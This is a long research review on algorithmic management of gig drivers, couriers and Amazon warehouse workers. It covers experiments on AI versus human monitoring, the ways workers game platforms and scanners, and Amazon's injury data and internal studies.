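Drivers for Uber Black, the company's limousine service, had a different experience in the same city. They were employed by limousine firms and formally had very flexible hours, but *Regulating Flexibility* (Oppegaard, 2020) found that they experienced the platform as an opaque form of management that limited this flexibility. The paper attributes the platform's effects partly to the drivers' employment arrangement and partly to the Uber Black market. Their case shows that drivers can be employees with flexible hours on paper and still not feel free.

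### Who depends on the app

Oppegaard's first reason implies that workers who rely on one platform should feel its power more, and several studies support this. *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy* (van Doorn, 2024) draws on five years of research into food delivery and domestic cleaning in Amsterdam, Berlin and New York. It builds on work by Juliet Schor and colleagues, who placed gig workers' attitudes to risk on a scale from consent to contestation. Workers who contested the risks tended to depend more on their platform earnings.

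Van Doorn agrees that dependence matters but objects to sorting workers into fixed groups. He argues that nearly all gig workers are ambivalent, because a platform protects them from some risks and exposes them to others. Their dependence also changes, for instance when they find another job or lose one, so a courier who once praised the app could come to resent it even if the software stayed the same.

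FAOS's *Working time patterns on digital platforms* (2025) reports on a Danish study of six years of Wolt data, which divided couriers into "dabblers" who work sporadically, "temporaries" who work part-time for a limited period, and "regulars" who work more or less full-time for up to two years. Most were dabblers or temporaries. Wolt's control can seem light to someone who delivers food on an occasional free evening, because they don't depend much on any one order.

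Wolt's leniency looks different to a courier who needs the money. In *A cycle of struggles in Copenhagen*, published by Notes from Below, a courier describes working four hours on a summer Friday night without a booked shift and earning 200 kroner, or about £6 an hour before tax. Couriers there wanted at least 140 kroner an hour at peak times to make up for quiet ones, but slow restaurants often made that impossible. In Budapest, Szabó (2025) found that Wolt relied on migrant couriers and outsourced their management to fleet companies, which controlled them more tightly. Wolt thus chooses which groups of workers to treat leniently, and it can change that choice.

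The mix of workers also affects what a survey would find. Suppose that 80 couriers work five hours a week each and 20 work 40 hours. If all the part-timers are content and all the full-timers are miserable, a survey of all 100 would show that 80 per cent are content, even though the miserable couriers do two-thirds of the work.

*Algorithmic Control in Platform Food Delivery Work* (Griesbach, Reich and colleagues, 2019) found that food-delivery companies varied in how much they restricted workers' freedom over their schedules and activities. A 2024 report for the Nordic Council of Ministers described the work of Foodora, Just Eat and Wolt couriers in Denmark and Norway as physically demanding and mentally exhausting.

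### Would a human boss feel any different?

In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) ran four experiments on whether people feel less controlled by a person than by software doing the same job, which interviews with drivers cannot show.

In one experiment, 157 students thought up ideas for a theme park over Zoom. After three minutes, they received a message saying that they were not producing enough. Some believed that a research assistant was monitoring them, and others believed that an AI was, though the "AI" was a Zoom account that the researchers had set up. Later, 31 per cent of the students with the supposed AI criticised the monitoring, compared with 7 per cent of the others. The students with the supposed AI also came up with fewer ideas in the next task, 6.1 on average against 8.4.

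The assistant had delivered the message in person, while the AI's message was written, so Schlund and Zitek repeated the experiment with 117 people and put both messages in writing. The differences were smaller but remained. Twelve per cent of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with nobody in the human group. The AI group also produced fewer ideas (6.2 on average, against 7.7) and reported less autonomy.

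The researchers count the lower output as resistance, which is doubtful because participants' loss of autonomy did not explain it in the second version. Participants may just have been unsettled. One student in the first version wrote that the AI's message made the situation "more stressful and less creative".

In the last experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre where either an algorithm or a person analysed a sample of their calls. Some read that the purpose was to evaluate them, and others that it was to give them feedback for their own development. They rated their autonomy on a scale from 1 to 7:

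| Purpose of the monitoring | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Developmental feedback | 3.18 | 3.03 |

People felt less autonomous when monitored by an algorithm than by a person only if the monitoring was used to evaluate them. When it was used to give feedback, the difference was small enough to be chance. Employers choose the purpose of monitoring, whichever technology they use. Among people monitored by an algorithm, the purpose made a difference of 0.69 points, nearly twice the 0.36-point difference between algorithm and person when the purpose was evaluation.

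This may explain why Raveendhran and Fast (2021) found the opposite, that people accept tracking more readily when they think only technology is doing it. Schlund and Zitek suggest that this finding applies to more developmental settings, where a human observer adds the discomfort of being judged. People may also object more to the idea of an AI manager than to having one. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment in which online workers showed no significant differences in performance, motivation or perceived fairness under human and AI management, although a survey in the same study found strong disapproval of replacing human managers.

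Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested working AI managers in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*. They had 382 players of the video game Minecraft make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the player as beginner, intermediate or advanced and paid them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI that followed human-defined rules paid 18 cents, about 40 per cent less, without a detectable drop in players' motivation or sense of fairness.

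When a second AI, trained on other people's assessments of gameplay videos, paid 11 cents, both motivation and perceived fairness fell. Dong and colleagues think that, up to a point, people are less easily offended by a low rating from a machine than from a person. They warn that this could allow "silent exploitation".

The players' own skill ratings suggest a less alarming explanation for part of the result. Sixty-one per cent called themselves intermediate, and the rule-based AI gave that rating 88 per cent of the time. It was less likely than human managers to rate players above their own estimate, but there was no clear evidence that it was more likely to rate them below that estimate. Many players therefore missed out on a generous bonus they had not expected. They could not talk to one another, so they had no way to find out that people with human managers were earning more. Drivers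 under dynamic pay face a similar problem because they cannot easily see what others earn for the same trip.

Real workplaces often use both software and human managers. Cheon and Erickson interviewed Amazon warehouse workers, some of whom had their own tricks for coping with the rate. The workers thought a manager could strengthen or weaken the algorithm's control over them, depending on whether the manager considered the context behind a bad number.

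### Can a contented worker be unfree?

Some philosophers hold an old view of freedom, on which people are unfree if someone has arbitrary power over them, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still unfree. By that standard, a company that can close a driver's account at will dominates the driver, however pleasant the work is and whether or not the driver feels controlled. On this view, the company holds the power, because the software has no will of its own to impose.

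In *Freedom under algorithms* (2025), Donoghue mentions this tradition but argues instead that people choose freely only if they can reasonably foresee what their choices will lead to. He imagines a woman who always orders the healthiest dish on the menu but gets a random one each time. She has plenty of choices but cannot use them to become healthier. He thinks gig workers are in a similar position when they cannot predict what an app will do if they reject an order.

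Donoghue adds that people have many ways of reading a human boss, learned from a lifetime of dealing with other people, and that these are useless with software. His argument applies best to pay formulas that are secret and keep changing. It applies less well to a warehouse rate of 120 items an hour, which workers know in advance and may still find oppressive. Clearer rules would answer his objection but leave the company with the power to set them.

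*When Algorithms Manage Humans* (Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues, 2025) suggests that clear rules can make even strict control workable. In a survey of 464 gig workers in India, supportive practices such as training and fair pay were linked to greater wellbeing at every level of algorithmic control. The link between these practices and performance was weakest at moderate levels of control, which the researchers attribute to moderate control being half-defined and confusing. But their questionnaire mainly measured how intense the control was and barely measured how clear it was, so it cannot confirm that explanation.

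### Consent by design, or a price worth paying?

Cameron has since developed the case that platforms design their workers' consent. In *Selling the self*, a 2025 research review, Cameron, Conzon and Lam describe a "platform paradox", in which workers are promised independent entrepreneurship but many report hardship. They cite US figures showing that nearly one in seven platform workers earned less than the federal minimum wage and 30 per cent relied on food assistance. They argue that companies keep workers invested by encouraging them to see themselves as the product, inviting them to bring their whole personality to work, and turning the work into a game.

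Those figures show that the work often pays badly, but workers may still have judged it correctly, because a badly paid job can be the best one available, as Oslo's drivers thought theirs was. Cameron and colleagues also note that the typical Uber driver stays for less than six months. Many people evidently try the job and decide against it, which suggests that they can judge it for themselves. Interviews with current drivers therefore miss many of those who disliked it.

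In *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), the economists Chen, Chevalier, Rossi and Oehlsen used Uber's data to estimate what flexibility is worth to drivers. They looked at when drivers chose to work to estimate the lowest pay they would accept at different hours. A mother might drive for 12 dollars an hour in the morning but want 35 dollars during the school pick-up. If the job pays 20 dollars an hour, she gains 8 dollars from a morning hour, but she would turn down a fixed shift containing one hour of each because it would leave her 7 dollars worse off. The economists estimated that drivers gained more than twice as much from Uber's flexible arrangement as they would have from less flexible ones.

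This is good evidence that drivers' enthusiasm for flexibility reflects a real benefit. But the benefit is the freedom to choose their hours, which does not require a secret pay formula. Until 2023, Uber's British drivers chose their hours and also knew the company's share of fares. Drivers who accept all of a job's terms may want the flexible hours and merely tolerate the rest.

Researchers could tell the two readings apart by giving a random half of a platform's drivers a clear statement of their hourly earnings after costs and of the company's share. If those drivers stayed as content and worked as much as before, their contentment was probably an informed judgement. If many of them cut their hours or left, it had depended on not knowing these figures. Another trial could vary how many choices the app offers while keeping pay and hours the same, to test whether small choices alone make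 people feel free.

Chan, Kyung and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?*, came close to that second trial. They worked with one of Asia's largest unions of delivery riders, recruited members who used the area's leading food-delivery app, and randomly assigned them to one of three arrangements. In the first, the algorithm allocated orders and riders had no say. In the second, called collaborative control, riders chose from a list of orders that the AI recommended. In the third, the AI did not intervene.

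Kyung's *Algorithm As Boss Or Coworker?* reports that riders who chose from the list took longer to deliver than those under ordinary control but made a higher profit. They also reported a greater sense of autonomy and proficiency than either of the other groups, so they felt freer choosing from a list drawn up by software than riders did working with no algorithm. They may have felt more capable because they were earning more than those under ordinary control, which weakens the case for treating the result as proof that companies can manufacture consent just by offering a list.

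It is less certain that they also earned more per hour, because the researchers measured profit per kilometre travelled. For example, a rider who makes 1 dollar per kilometre and covers 12 kilometres in an hour earns 12 dollars. If choosing orders raises the profit to 1.10 dollars per kilometre but slows the rider to 10 kilometres an hour, hourly earnings fall to 11 dollars.

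## How do drivers and couriers game the system?

Gaming a platform means using its rules or software in ways the company did not intend, usually to earn more for the same work. Drivers and couriers do this by refusing or dropping jobs, going offline together to push up prices, giving the software false data, and influencing the customers who rate them. Interviews and forum posts leave little doubt that workers do all of these things, but they are much weaker evidence of how often workers do them or how much money they make from them.

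### Refusing and dropping jobs

Many platforms let workers refuse jobs, so the simplest tactic is to accept only the better ones. A Deliveroo courier in Berlin at first accepted every order, but long trips often left the courier in places with no further work. The courier then began rejecting up to four orders in a row and taking only short ones. These could pay just €4.80, but the courier could fit four or five into an hour, which comes to between €19 and €24.

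This courier was one of 43 workers for Uber, Deliveroo and the cleaning platform Helpling whom researchers interviewed in Berlin. When many couriers rejected the same bad order, they could force Deliveroo to raise the pay to get the food delivered, even though they had not coordinated.

In the United States, DoorDash drivers tried to organise such refusals. Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, two drivers in Pennsylvania, noticed that when one driver declined a delivery, DoorDash offered it to another for slightly more. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group, #DeclineNow, which urged drivers to reject anything under $7. According to Bloomberg's *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021), DoorDash's minimum was then $3, the group had 40,000 members, and Levy was rejecting about 99 per cent of his offers.

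The higher offer goes to the next driver, so refusing only pushes up pay if most other drivers refuse too. Suppose each refusal adds 50 cents. An order that starts at $3 must be refused eight times in a row to reach $7. That happens 43 per cent of the time if nine in ten drivers hold out for $7, but only about once in 250 orders if half of them do.

This may be why the group's moderators were so strict. They suspended members who questioned the $7 rule, and one former moderator said she had suspended hundreds of people. They could not discipline newcomers this way, whom DoorDash attracted with bonuses and who might never have heard of the campaign. The legal scholar Veena Dubal told Bloomberg that drivers who try to turn the algorithm to their advantage are "always really disappointed in the end".

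An individual driver can still earn more by picking orders. Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers' #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* reports on a trial that drivers ran themselves. Before costs, drivers who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour, or 68 cents a mile, while those who chose their orders earned $21.15 an hour, or $1.26 a mile. The campaign estimated costs at 57.5 cents a mile, the US tax authority's standard deduction. If the figures cover all the miles driven, that would leave about $11.50 an hour for the selective drivers and $1.90 for the rest.

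Each figure comes from only about nine hours of work, so a good evening or a better neighbourhood could explain part of the gap. The trial measured what drivers gain by leaving bad orders to someone else. If every driver became equally picky, DoorDash would have to pay more for those orders or leave them undelivered.

Members of #DeclineNow said they had raised pay across the country, but Bloomberg found no reliable way to measure the campaign's effect. The minimum later went down, and in KQED's *Why some DoorDash drivers are on strike*, drivers complained of base pay as low as $2, down from $3. Pay might have fallen further without #DeclineNow, but the campaign did not get DoorDash to adopt a $7 minimum.

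Drivers also choose their trips to get the most from bonuses. When Uber offered to lower its commission to 10 per cent for drivers in Berlin who completed 50 trips in a week, one driver quickly reached 50 with short trips between tourist sights, then waited near the airport for long fares. The driver may have earned more from the bonus than Uber intended, but still completed the trips Uber had asked for.

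Cancelling an accepted job can bring penalties, so some drivers get the passenger to cancel instead. In *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, Cameron and Rahman describe drivers at airports who phone passengers to ask where they are going. If the drivers dislike the destination, they invent a reason for the passenger to cancel. The drivers then stay at the front of the queue, while the passenger may have to pay a cancellation fee.

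Other drivers ignored requests they did not want. Mareike Möhlmann, Lior Zalmanson and Ola Henfridsson interviewed Uber drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts from a drivers' forum. Warwick Business School's summary of their study quotes a driver who had ignored requests for UberPOOL, a service in which strangers share a car. The requests stopped after two or three days. The driver was delighted, but guessed that Uber meant it as a punishment.

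### Going offline to raise the price

Drivers on the same forum also discussed logging off together. If enough of them do, they may trigger surge pricing and can then log back on for the higher fares. "Guys stay logged off until surge," one wrote. Another warned that Uber would find out, and the first replied that the company already knew, because this happened every week.

In 2019 ABC News reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, did this several times a night, for a minute or two at a time.

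A log-off is hard to sustain because each driver is tempted to break it. Suppose 40 drivers are waiting at an airport where a trip pays £20, and the price rises by £8 if 30 of them log off for ten minutes. The price soon falls again because all 30 come back at once. If ten passengers accept the higher price before then, each returning driver has a one in three chance of the extra £8. That chance is worth £2.67 on average, whereas a guaranteed £8 would make the wait well worth it.

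A driver who stays online competes with ten others instead of 39, and so gets a £20 trip almost at once. If the driver's time is worth £20 an hour, the ten minutes saved are worth £3.33, more than the £2.67. If exactly 30 drivers are taking part, one defection also cancels the surge for the rest, but if there are 31, the surge survives, and a driver who goes back online just before the others can get the £28 fare for certain.

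Whether this temptation exists depends on how many passengers there are. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, analysed a game in which two drivers compete for between one and two passengers on average. The fare rises as drivers go offline, and drivers who come back can take a passenger before it falls. With a £20 fare and a maximum surge of £8, their formula gives each driver these average earnings:

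| What the driver does | 1.2 passengers | 1.9 passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Stays online, as does the other | £12.00 | £19.00 |
| Goes offline, as does the other | £16.80 | £26.60 |
| Stays online while the other goes offline | £21.33 | £23.79 |
| Goes offline while the other stays online | £4.27 | £21.41 |

With 1.2 passengers, a driver earns more by staying online whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both went offline. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With 1.9 passengers, there is little risk of missing out, so a driver earns more by going offline whatever the other does. Drivers should therefore be most likely to stick to a log-off when there are almost as many passengers as drivers, for instance after several flights have landed. These figures assume that passengers accept any fare. If some give up when the price rises, staying online becomes more attractive.

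Logging off together can leave drivers worse off as a group, even when all of them stick to it. Yu, Ma and Wierman (2022), in *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms*, modelled a busy district where drivers go offline when the price drops below one level and return when it reaches another. They proved that this can be an equilibrium, meaning that no driver gains by acting differently alone. But in a sufficiently dense market, it lowers drivers' total earnings after the cost of waiting. Some drivers get a better price, but many others get a worse one as the price falls after everyone returns, and drivers wait longer overall.

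The model compares drivers' log-offs with a platform that sets prices to maximise the combined benefit to passengers and drivers. The result could differ if the platform set prices to maximise its own profit, because drivers would then have less to lose by disrupting those prices.

The public cannot see how many drivers are logged in, so Schröder and colleagues looked in Uber's prices for signs that drivers were logging off. They collected about 28 million price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas over almost four weeks in 2019. Surge prices at Reagan National airport repeatedly rose and fell in the evenings in ways that did not match the passenger capacity of arriving planes. Prices followed a similar pattern in several other cities, including Warsaw, Montreal and Chicago.

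The researchers consider log-offs a likely explanation in those cities, but acknowledge that the prices do not prove it. Pricing software can also cause such swings without drivers coordinating. Yu and colleagues cite a model in which the number of drivers rises and falls in cycles because the platform switches between only two prices.

### Giving the software false data

Amazon Flex is an app through which people deliver parcels and groceries in their own cars. In 2020, its drivers noticed smartphones hanging in trees near Amazon depots and Whole Foods shops around Chicago. Amazon's software offered jobs partly based on how close a driver was, and a phone outside the door registered as closer than one in a car parked a block away.

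Pluralistic's *Algorithms and worker power* presents this as a way for drivers to cope with Amazon's impossible quotas. But according to Roberts (2020), in *The bizarre reason Amazon drivers are hanging phones in trees*, an intermediary seems to have run the scheme and probably took $8 of the $18 that drivers earned per hour. Some drivers may have lacked the documents required for the job, which would have made it hard for them to bargain over that cut.

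Other drivers lost work and complained to Amazon. Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Say Smartphones-In-Trees Scheme Has Been Thwarted* reports that within days of the first news story, drivers in several cities were getting more offers again, even miles from a shop. So the phones had mainly moved jobs from some drivers to others, with a middleman taking a share.

Amazon's priorities made the scheme possible. A person familiar with the system told Bloomberg that when executives designed the system, they discussed ways to spread the work among drivers but put fast delivery first.

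In Indonesia, some drivers use modified apps that misreport their location. According to Pluralistic, the apps let drivers book passengers arriving at a railway station without first driving into the dangerous traffic outside it. This makes the work safer for them, though they may be taking passengers from drivers who went into the traffic.

Workers also share accounts. Deliveroo used to give couriers in Berlin earlier access to shifts if they had good attendance records. One courier had a German class that ended ten minutes after a shift began, and feared that missing the first hour would mean worse shifts later. Another, who sometimes could not get across the city in time, had a friend log in for him. The record showed him as present, so he kept his place in the group that booked first. A courier who held a shift without working it could keep someone else from booking it. Deliveroo has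 since changed how couriers book shifts.

### Working on the customer

Platforms save money on supervisors by having customers rate the workers. Customers are easier to persuade, mislead or avoid than software, and Cameron and Rahman studied how workers do so. Cameron used her research on ride-hailing drivers, while Rahman worked and hired on a platform for freelancers. Between them they conducted more than 180 interviews, and Rahman also analysed messages between freelancers and clients from 200 projects.

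Researchers found that workers have the most room to resist before a job begins, when the customer cannot yet rate them. Drivers cancelled on passengers who sounded rude or rushed, accepting a penalty to avoid a bad rating. Some freelancers refused to start until the client had promised them a five-star rating.

Once a job is under way, workers can game the system only if the customer cooperates or does not notice. Some drivers ended a trip just before the destination so that a displeased passenger could not rate them, but they lost part of the fare and the platform's insurance for the last stretch. One freelancer who had failed to finish an app refunded part of the fee, then withheld the code until the client gave him a perfect rating, which would have hidden the failure from later clients.

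After the job, workers can do little except dispute a rating or retaliate. Drivers who expected a low rating sometimes gave the passenger one first because they believed the company would then discount the passenger's complaint. They had no inside knowledge of how the company treated cases where both sides gave low ratings, so the tactic may not have protected anyone.

Cameron told Knowledge@Wharton that platforms could detect much of this but probably do not monitor the conversations. Her study shows how the tactics work, and its messages between freelancers and clients are better evidence than recollections alone. But the researchers did not count how often workers tried each tactic or how often it worked.

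Some workers arrange work directly with customers, outside the platform. Helpling keeps around 30 per cent of what cleaners in Berlin earn, and many visit the same homes every two weeks, so both sides can save money by dealing directly. But Helpling charges up to €500 when it discovers such an arrangement. One cleaner who suggested it to a customer was afraid he would report her, but he instead gave her a €15 tip to make up for what Helpling had taken. UNSW BusinessThink's *How Uber drivers revolt against algorithmic management* reports that many drivers were starting to build private transport businesses from passengers they had met through the app.

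These arrangements free workers from the platform's ratings and fees for those jobs and do little harm to other workers. But they depend on regular customers, and a food courier who spends thirty seconds at each door has little chance of finding any.

### How common is gaming, and who pays for it?

Researchers have only recently begun to measure gaming systematically. *Measuring Algoactivism in Gig Work* (de Jong, Remus and Weber, 2025) presents a 15-item questionnaire for doing this. Much of the earlier work drew on interviews or forums. *Gamification and work games* (Vasudevan and Chan, 2022), for example, describes drivers on a forum who exploited Uber's bonus features in unintended ways, and others who played along and worked as much as they could. Forum threads cannot show which group is larger among Uber's drivers.

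The most basic tactic is to decline requests, but many platform workers said they could not do this without losing bonuses, getting less work or even facing deactivation. They were responding to surveys by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, which Williams and Rani draw on in *Resilience through resistance*.

Williams and Rani cite an index of platform workers' protests up to January 2020, in which log-offs and other digital strikes were the most common form, at 38 per cent. But only about 9 per cent of the taxi drivers in the ILO's surveys had taken part in organised protests. These figures also don't measure gaming well, because an index of protests would probably miss drivers who quietly go offline for two minutes to raise the next fare.

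DoorDash has provided indirect evidence that refusals are common. According to KQED, the company told NPR that it does not show drivers the full amount of large tips in advance because of how many would repeatedly decline other deliveries. It would have little reason to hide the tips if only a few drivers were choosing their orders carefully. Platforms could determine how common these tactics are from their own logs, which record every refusal and every driver who goes offline just before a surge.

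Gaming the system also takes resources, and some workers have more of them than others. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, a study of Uber, found that drivers differ in their capacity to use the algorithm, the market and their own voice to gain more control. A driver who needs money for fuel may have to accept a bad offer that a driver with savings can reject.

When gaming works, it mostly raises one worker's income without changing the rules, and when it does change them, the change is often unwelcome. Dasgupta found that platforms close the gaps workers exploit, so workers unwittingly help tighten control over themselves. Vasudevan and Chan cite the writer Sarah Mason's argument that logging off may give drivers a sense of autonomy while strengthening their consent to the rules.

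In *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, Wang and Fielbaum (2026) simulated 500 drivers in Manhattan, using language models that tried to maximise each driver's income. The platform offered idle drivers money to move to another zone. The simulated drivers declined about 80 per cent of these offers when they did not know the platform's rules, and 25 per cent when they did. Some apparent defiance may therefore be caution about offers that drivers cannot evaluate, though human drivers might react differently.

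In other runs, some drivers used the AI to decide while the rest followed the platform's instructions. When the platform sent cars to places where it had just missed passengers, the AI-assisted drivers gained almost entirely at the expense of the others. When the platform used a forecast of demand to position cars, the AI-assisted drivers earned more by serving passengers the platform would otherwise have lost.

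## How do warehouse workers resist when every scan is timed?

Most of the tactics that drivers and couriers use depend on being able to refuse a job offer. A picker in an Amazon warehouse gets no offers. The scanner shows the next item, and a picker who ignores it builds up time off task. Pickers are hourly employees at a fixed workplace, so they cannot raise their pay by going offline together or switch to a rival company for the evening. But unlike most drivers, they can appeal to a manager on the same floor. Pickers therefore resist largely by improving their numbers or persuading a manager.

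### What the scanner misses

Cheon and Erickson did their fieldwork online because their access to the warehouses was restricted. Between September 2020 and June 2022 they followed two Reddit forums and a Discord channel run by Amazon workers, for at least twenty hours a week in the busiest months. They interviewed 16 members of these groups, who worked in 16 warehouses in 12 states as pickers, packers and stowers (who put goods on shelves). Many others refused to talk, some because they suspected that the researchers worked for Amazon and some because, they said, they had no energy left. The study is therefore good evidence of what workers say they do, but the researchers did not observe them doing it.

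Restocking packing stations, moving empty containers and training newcomers involve no scans, so someone has to enter a code to account for the time. A scanner that suddenly logs its user out also leaves a gap in the scans. One worker interviewed said breaks counted against the rate, so people worked faster afterwards to catch up. The same worker said reaching 99.6 per cent of the rate counted as underperformance unless the manager accepted an excuse.

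The software wrongly recorded one interviewee as on break for an hour. She cleared it up easily, which she put down to getting on well with her managers. Another interviewee said managers sometimes blamed him for gaps that were not his fault. Managers also alter records for their own benefit, because Amazon measures them too. According to one worker, some hid working hours in the system so that their department's output per hour would not look bad.

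The US Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report on Amazon by the committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders, describes a worker who, in December 2023, explained 48 minutes of idle time by saying he had needed the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for walking in the million-square-foot warehouse and gave him a written warning for the other 34. Some workers now keep their own evidence. One times everything on a watch, and another carries a notebook.

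### The tricks

Workers described many ways to improve their numbers or get some rest, which they call tricks:

| Trick | How it works | What the worker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Batch scanning | A stower with ten copies of a book scans one copy and the shelf ten times, then shelves the whole pile at once | Fewer movements and a faster recorded pace |
| Virtual picking | A picker prints the barcodes of items and shelves and scans them all from one spot | Fewer trips and a higher rate |
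| Cherry-picking | A picker with a spread-out route logs out for five minutes, until the software gives the route to someone else | Probably a shorter route |
| Pick and choose | A picker does small items such as chocolate bars first and heavy ones such as popcorn machines later | A lead over the target |
| Menu screen | A picker opens a menu that stops the count of time since the last scan | A toilet visit that does not hurt the numbers |
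| Covering | A neighbour scans an item at an absent colleague's station | A few more minutes away |
| Held-back scan | A worker leaves an item one scan short of finished before a break and scans it afterwards | A slightly longer break |

Cheon and Erickson distinguish three forms of resistance. In active consent-resistance, workers accept the employer's rules but get around the software, as in virtual picking or a dash to the toilet in the two or three minutes before the system records time off task. Passive consent-resistance means breaking a workplace rule unnoticed while keeping up the rate. For example, workers whose stations have no chairs sit on cases of bottled water. Non-consenting resistance means refusing to cooperate at all. For example, some workers clocked in with an app that faked their phone's location, then came late or left early.

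Most of the tricks belong to the first form. The researchers take the idea of consent from Burawoy's factory study, but the operators he studied could earn a bonus. Workers told the Senate investigators that Amazon gave them no raise or promotion for beating the rate. They could lose their jobs for missing it. A worker who runs to the toilet under that threat may be playing a game, but may also just be afraid.

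The three forms also do not show which tricks reduce the strain on a worker's body. Batch scanning reduces it because the stower reaches for the shelf fewer times to put away the same books. Covering and the menu screen give workers a short rest. Cherry-picking may save one picker a long walk, but a colleague then has to make it.

The "pick and choose" tactic mainly helps workers meet their target. Suppose the rate is 300 items an hour. A picker who spends 45 minutes on chocolate bars at 360 an hour has picked 270, and needs only 30 more in the last 15 minutes. That leaves 30 seconds for each popcorn machine instead of 12. The heavy lifting is less rushed, but the picker has worked faster than the rate for most of the hour, and Amazon still gets its 300 items.

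Cheon and Erickson think Amazon is unlikely to act against these tricks, because most of them serve its interest in high rates. They also suspect that interviewees kept quiet about tricks the company could detect and stop. The study may therefore be missing the tricks that harm Amazon most.

Tricks can also make the job harder for people who don't use them. Amazon says it bases its expectations on what the team at a site achieves in a given week, adjusted for things like the season. Suppose 100 stowers each handle 250 items an hour, and 40 of them start using batch scanning to record 300. The average rises to 270. If Amazon adopts that as its expectation, the other 60 are 7 per cent short, even though they are working as fast as before.

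Amazon also told the Senate HELP Committee that it compares workers with others doing the same job at the same site, and that the slowest 5 per cent may face discipline. In 2020, only those who also worked at half the expected rate or less could be disciplined this way. The investigators could not establish whether that condition still holds. Amazon says it dismisses very few people this way.

Amazon offers games of its own on workstation screens, in which workers advance by working faster. A junior manager showed the investigators an internal page stating that workers who used the games became 20 per cent more productive over time, though this may partly reflect who chooses to play. Amazon says the games are voluntary and not meant to speed anyone up, but it instructed managers to check that they were switched on.

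### Pace and injury

Workers who cannot keep up even with tricks may skip safety steps. The Senate HELP Committee interviewed 135 current and former workers, many of whom described doing this. They reached overhead because fetching a step stool took too long, and they lifted items alone that Amazon's rules said two people should lift. A colleague who stopped to help could build up idle time. One worker asked for help with a 90-pound item, was told to hurry up, and ended up with three bulging discs and four dislocated ribs.

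Workers reported rates of up to 450 picks an hour. At a machine that seals envelopes, the rate was 600 an hour, or one every six seconds. That is 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. Amazon denies having fixed quotas, but the investigators saw expected rates on a whiteboard when they toured a warehouse in Maryland.

Amazon objects that 135 people are a tiny fraction of its workforce. A more serious weakness is that they volunteered, and people with injuries had more reason to come forward. The injury records that employers must file with the government avoid this problem. They cover injuries and illnesses that require more than first aid, and the committee's staff used them to calculate Amazon's rate per 100 full-time workers:

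| Year | Amazon warehouses | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon prefers this comparison because its warehouses are large, but it employs nearly 80 per cent of the people who work in warehouses of that size, so the comparison is largely with its own warehouses. Amazon's 2023 rate was 36 per cent higher than the average of 4.8 for US warehouses of all sizes. From 2017 to 2023, its rate was nearly double the overall rate at all other companies' warehouses.

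Amazon points out that its injury rate fell by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2023 while its deliveries got faster. The table shows that almost all of this fall came in 2020. Amazon also attributes its faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers, not to pushing people harder. If that is right, delivery times are little guide to how fast people work at their stations, and cannot show that a faster pace is safe.

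High injury rates alone do not prove that pace causes the injuries. The Senate HELP Committee's interim report *Peak Seasons, Peak Injuries* (2024) called the warehouses especially dangerous around the Prime Day sale and the winter holidays. Workers on the forums said the picking rate rose from about 200 to 420 an hour in peak season. But orders also surge then, so fuller aisles and tired or inexperienced staff could also contribute.

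In the early months of the pandemic, Amazon stopped disciplining people for slow work and allowed unlimited unpaid leave, and injuries fell to 40 per cent below their 2019 level. Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study, analysed data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and concluded that both policies had reduced injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. According to the Senate HELP Committee, executives refused to keep the policies and asked for proposals that would not reduce productivity.

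The study is inconclusive because the pandemic changed much else in those months, and warnings may have gone to workers already slowed by pain. Workers also remained under pressure while Amazon paused warnings for slowness, because warehouse managers gave out more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety.

In 2022 a second internal team, Core AI, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that workers who handled 250 items an hour had about half the injury rate of those who handled 100, and suggested that slower workers were frailer. But the team had no data on the rates workers were told to reach and could not follow workers over time. A picker who hurt a shoulder and slowed down would appear in its data as a slow worker with an injury. Workers hurt by the pace may also leave, so those still working at high speeds are the ones who can bear it.

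Another study, Project Elderwand, proposed a limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift to protect workers' backs. Pickers averaged 2,398. The researchers estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1 per cent. It would cut average picks by the same percentage, so they may have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. They also estimated that every 100 extra picks raised the risk of injury by 0.7 to 0.9 per cent. If that is a relative increase, cutting the average by 458 picks to meet the limit would lower the risk by only 3 or 4 per cent.

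Amazon says a pilot of Elderwand's forced breaks showed they were ineffective. But its own witness testified in a legal case that the software could not enforce the limit on picks, so the pilot did not test whether fewer picks would prevent injuries.

A trial of job rotation came closer to testing the effect of repetition. For three months in 2021, pickers at an Amazon warehouse in Washington State spent at least a quarter of their shift on a different task. Muscle and joint injuries fell by half. Average output dropped from 300 picks an hour to 260, then rose above 300. One warehouse has few injuries in three months, so chance could explain much of the improvement, but the trial gave Amazon a reason to run a larger one. The Senate HELP Committee found no evidence that the company made the programme permanent, although Amazon has said publicly that it uses some job rotation.

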